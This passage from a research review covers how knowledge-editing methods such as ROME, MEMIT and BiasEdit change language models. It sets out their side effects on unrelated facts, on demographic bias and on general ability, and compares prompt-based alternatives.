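To have the texts from Seesaw-CF rated blind, the researchers would also have to remove the names and mix the texts with unedited descriptions of real women. Otherwise, a rater who reads that Schawlow is female could guess at once that the text comes from the edited model.

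## Why edits spread and what later tests show

Seesaw-CF shows that an edit can damage other facts about a person, but not how. A later study of what happens inside edited models, *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation. It found that ROME and MEMIT mostly leave the old fact in place and override it with a much stronger signal for the new one.

### How an edit drowns out the old fact

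Both methods change feed-forward layers. Later attention layers pass information between words, giving some words more weight than others. Holmov and colleagues measured how strongly each layer pushes the model toward an answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's push toward the new value was 4.55 after a ROME edit, compared with 0.13 for an original fact. The later attention layers then also pushed strongly toward the new value. The later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit, which suggests that they were still processing the old fact.

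Editing also led GPT-2 XL to assign much higher probabilities to the false facts than it had assigned to the true ones. The average rose from 0.045 for the original facts before editing to 0.87 for the edited facts after ROME and 0.61 after MEMIT. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, where ROME raised the average eightfold but only to 0.0002.

To find out whether the old facts survive, the team tried to bring them back by removing weights. They trained a mask, a grid $K$ of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in the edited layer, and multiplied it with the edited weights $\hat W$:

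$$W_{\text{pruned}}=\hat W\odot K$$

The team trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits together. In the mask, a one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. Training rewarded the mask for making the model prefer the old value again, and penalized it for deleting many weights or changing the model's overall output.

The team then applied the mask to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. In GPT-2 XL, the mask deleted 10 percent of the edited layer's weights, and the model again preferred the old value in 82 percent of cases. For MEMIT and the other two models, the rate was 68 to 79 percent. This is strong evidence that most of the old facts survive, since a mask can't restore old answers it was never trained on unless the model still holds them. It is weaker evidence about facts in general, because the new edits covered the same ten kinds of fact as the training edits.

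The mask also made new edits harder, cutting ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 percent. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits need the deleted weights to work. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded, so ROME must sometimes work without those weights.

### Which side effects this explains

The mechanism is consistent with the damage to other facts about the same person. Wang and colleagues, who ran the Eiffel Tower test, had already described a related problem they call attention drift. After an edit, the model attends too strongly to the edited subject, which corrupts its answers to questions about that subject that are unrelated to the edit. The researchers proposed restraining the attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) where the drift occurs.

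The same thing could have happened to Lee Alvin DuBridge. After his gender edit, his name would carry a very strong signal for "female". If later layers attend to that signal even when the prompt asks about his work, it could outweigh "physics". The model would then still store the right field but fail to produce it. Applying a mask to the edited GPT-J would test whether it produces the right fields again. Holmov and colleagues checked only the facts they had edited.

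Over-attention explains much less about how edits affect other people. Under the update rules of ROME and MEMIT, another name triggers the edit's signal only to the extent that the model encodes it like the edited name. The signal favors the new value, so this leakage should raise scores in the cross-subject test, where the new value is always right. That matches MEMIT's citizenship, birthplace and gender edits to GPT-J, which mostly raised confidence, but not its language edits, which mostly lowered it. This leakage also can't explain the largest losses in the study, those of East Asian and African subjects after citizenship edits, because they came from MEND. Holmov and colleagues did not test MEND or constrained fine-tuning.

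The mechanism also does not by itself predict more harm to one group than another. It could harm some groups more if the model encodes their members' names more alike, so that an edit to one person affects more of the others. It could also do so if the model stores facts about some groups more weakly, since those facts are easier to override. Researchers could measure both, but Holmov and colleagues did not break down their results by group.

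### Entertainers become Albanian politicians

Pope and colleagues ran the closest later test of how edited models describe people. They used ROME to make ten edits in a row to Llama 3 8B. The edits changed details such as the year Thomas Farnaby died and the university linked to Gar Forman, and one gave Tirana, Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died. None changed anyone's gender, ethnicity or citizenship.

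The team then compared what the model wrote before and after the edits. One set of prompts was BOLD, 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia that researchers use to look for stereotyped text. The team sorted these into 50 clusters of similar prompts and tested one proposed difference per cluster in their blind test, with a language model as judge. On average over three runs, about 37 of the 50 differences passed. Given one text from each version, the judge would correctly tell which version wrote each about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

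In one cluster, the original model mostly described people as entertainers and got only minor details wrong. The edited model often described them as political figures with ties to Albania or the USSR. In other cases it ignored the prompt and wrote about politics in Belarus, or answered as if filling in a psychological questionnaire. Pope and colleagues attribute the political theme to the content of the edits. The edits' mention of Tirana, Albania's capital, is an obvious source of the ties to Albania. The link to the USSR is looser, although one edit concerned the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, and another placed someone in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic.

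These changes barely showed up on a standard benchmark, in which the team also measured how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it agreed with statements about personality and values. Across 135 categories, the probability of agreement changed by an average of only 0.015. When the model responded to the same statements in free text, about 41 of 135 proposed differences passed. This supports the decision of Halevy and colleagues to have people read the edited model's writing as well as score its short answers.

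The experiment shows that edits can distort descriptions of people unrelated to the edits, but it does not replicate the finding of demographic bias. Describing an actor as an Albanian politician is misinformation but not in itself prejudice, and the team did not compare how often such errors affected different groups. BOLD would allow such a comparison, because it has separate sets of prompts about gender and race.

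The number of differences also depends on which model is the judge. Across three sets of prompts, an average of 29 differences passed with the team's main judge, compared with 14 and 17 with two others. With all three judges, more differences passed after the edits than in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one judge.

### General damage as a rival explanation

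Ten edits in a row may simply have made the model worse at writing. Even one ROME edit can do this. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, a single edit raised it from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in extreme cases to more than one million. In Llama 3.2, it rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), He, Song and colleagues tested how accumulating edits affected a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. Its average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 53.5 to 50.7 percent after ten ROME edits, and to zero after 100. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) similarly reports that, across several editing methods, models keep their general abilities for only a few dozen edits, although larger and instruction-tuned models degrade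 less.

Ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B would therefore probably cause mild damage, which might well make the model wander off topic. But general damage doesn't explain why it wandered to Albania. Most likely, the damage made the model more prone to leave the topic, and the edits supplied the new subject. Repeating the experiment with ten edits about a different subject, such as music, would test this. If the model still wandered but now wrote about musicians, the content of the edits would be determining the new subject.

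General damage is a less likely explanation for MEMIT's side effects, at least when MEMIT makes its edits in a single batch. Holmov and colleagues found that 1,000 MEMIT edits made together raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only from 17.8 to 17.9. But when He and colleagues applied MEMIT repeatedly to two models with 7 billion weights, MEMIT's scores fell to zero.

### Edits meant to reduce bias

If edits can increase a model's prejudice by accident, they might also be used to reduce it. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach of MEND for this purpose, training an editor network to change a few layers so that the model assigns equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. One pair is "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". To preserve the model's language ability, the training also penalizes any change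 in the probability of a meaningless version, such as one with "fish" in place of "soft".

The usual measure is the stereotype score, the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence. The ideal is 50. In Llama 3 8B, BiasEdit lowered the score for gender from 72.3 to 49.2, for race from 65.0 to 53.5 and for religion from 60.9 to 51.1. None of the three older methods tested on that model came as close to 50.

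Xu and colleagues describe their method's effect on language ability as little to none, but Llama 3 became 10 to 13 percentage points worse at ranking meaningful sentences above meaningless ones. This makes the stereotype score harder to interpret, because a model that could no longer process language would choose between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences at random and score about 50, which is the ideal. Something similar happened when the team removed the penalty that protects language ability. GPT-2 medium then had an almost ideal gender score of 52.6, but it ranked the meaningful sentence first only about 41 percent of the time, down from 93 percent.

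In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in edits meant to reduce harmful output. Some answers that an automatic classifier rated safe were just one word repeated over and over. Xu and colleagues tested BiasEdit only on prewritten sentences, so their results don't show whether it improves the text a model generates.

Ordinary fact-editing methods do much worse at this task. In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the link between gender and occupation from Llama 3.2 3B with ROME, its variant R-ROME, MEND and MEMIT. Before editing, the model continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 53 percent of the time and "he" 2 percent. After editing, it used "he" 100 percent of the time. Across all test prompts, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" rose from 0.26 to more than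 0.90 with every method.

The edited models also ignored pronoun clues in the prompt. A second set of prompts included a clue such as "his" or "her", and the team scored the model from −1 to 1 on how well its next pronoun agreed with the clue. With all four methods, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.00, which is what a model would get by choosing the same pronoun whatever the clue. Qin and colleagues think the failure was predictable, because these methods replace one answer with another, while fairness here requires a balance between two. Holmov and colleagues' measurements support this view, since ROME and MEMIT edits gave one answer a very high probability, which makes such methods badly suited to leaving a model undecided.

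### Does reducing one bias increase another?

BiasEdit aims for that balance, but it might still disturb biases that nobody meant to change. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested for such side effects with four techniques on ten models. Each of the 160 runs targeted one type of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four. The main score combines the stereotype score with a test of language ability, so it falls if a model becomes either more biased or less coherent.

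The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6 percent of runs. Scores on the other three kinds of bias became significantly worse in 31.5 percent of measurements. Side effects are therefore common, but some of the worse scores may reflect a loss of coherence rather than stronger prejudice. The results are also weak evidence about weight editing in particular, because only one of the four techniques, BiasEdit, changes the weights. Two others alter the model's internal states while it runs, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

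BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score most often, in 72.5 percent of its runs, compared with 45 percent for the instruction in the prompt. But its results also varied most from model to model, and Chand and colleagues trained its editor on examples from the same benchmark they used for scoring, which may have inflated its success rate. They also counted any fall in the score as a success, even if it fell below 50, where the model prefers the opposite stereotype.

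### Leaving the weights alone

Another way to avoid these side effects is to leave the model's weights unchanged and instead store new facts in a separate memory, put them in the prompt or adjust the model's internal states as it runs. In the first version of their paper, Halevy and colleagues say they studied weight editing because it is less predictable and less controllable than these methods.

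He and colleagues compared both families. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of correct answers, for Llama 3.1 8B after each method had applied a whole dataset of edits one after another. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME and MEMIT, with added constraints to protect existing knowledge. GRACE stores edits in a separate memory and uses them to alter the model's internal states. IKE and ICE put the new fact in the prompt, and IKE also includes worked examples. SCR, the team's own method, searches a store of written facts and adds any relevant ones to the prompt.

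| Method | Changes weights? | Edited facts | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions | Consequences of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | Yes | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | No | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| IKE | No | 95.9 | 97.7 | 4.7 | 52.4 |
| ICE | No | 74.8 | 72.8 | 27.9 | 53.8 |
| SCR | No | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

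SCR averaged 55.6 across the four tests, while AlphaEdit averaged 35.5. Models using the prompt-based methods were far better at inferring what follows from an edit. But IKE and ICE had an unrealistic advantage because they were given the relevant fact instead of searching for it.

The column for unrelated questions matters most for spillover, and its results are mixed. IKE did worse than AlphaEdit, perhaps because the extra text in the prompt distracted the model. SCR did slightly better than the unedited model on these questions, but on a second dataset it cut Llama 2's score from 29.7 to 11.6. GRACE did little harm to unrelated facts, but failed whenever the wording of a question changed. Leaving the weights alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's other answers stay the same, but it does make the damage easy to undo, because deleting the stored fact restores the original model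 exactly.

He and colleagues did not measure demographic bias, and a fact in the prompt could still elicit prejudiced text. A model told that Arthur Leonard Schawlow is female may describe him in sexist terms if it already writes that way about women. Researchers could therefore use prompting as a control for Seesaw-CF, giving the unedited GPT-J the new gender in the prompt and comparing its text with the edited model's. If both models' text were equally sexist, the prejudice would predate the edit. If only the edited model called Schawlow a cat, the change to the weights would be the cause.

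### Newer editors and newer models

These later studies do not repeat the original tests. Pope et al. and He et al. used other datasets and did not break down the effects of factual edits by demographic group. The debiasing studies tested stereotyped sentences and pronouns. The Seesaw-CF results cover only GPT-J, from 2021, and four 2023 models with about 7 billion weights each. If larger models resist damage better, as *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* reports, their losses may be smaller.

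AlphaEdit would be a good choice for a new test because general damage would be a much less likely explanation for any side effects. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the reasoning model that He and colleagues edited still solved 53.1 percent of the mathematics problems, almost as many as before. But AlphaEdit lowered Llama 3.1's score on unrelated questions from 14.3 to 8.4 percent, so a method that preserves a model's skill at mathematics can still damage what it has learned about other people. Holmov and colleagues have not yet tested whether AlphaEdit also works by drowning out the old fact.
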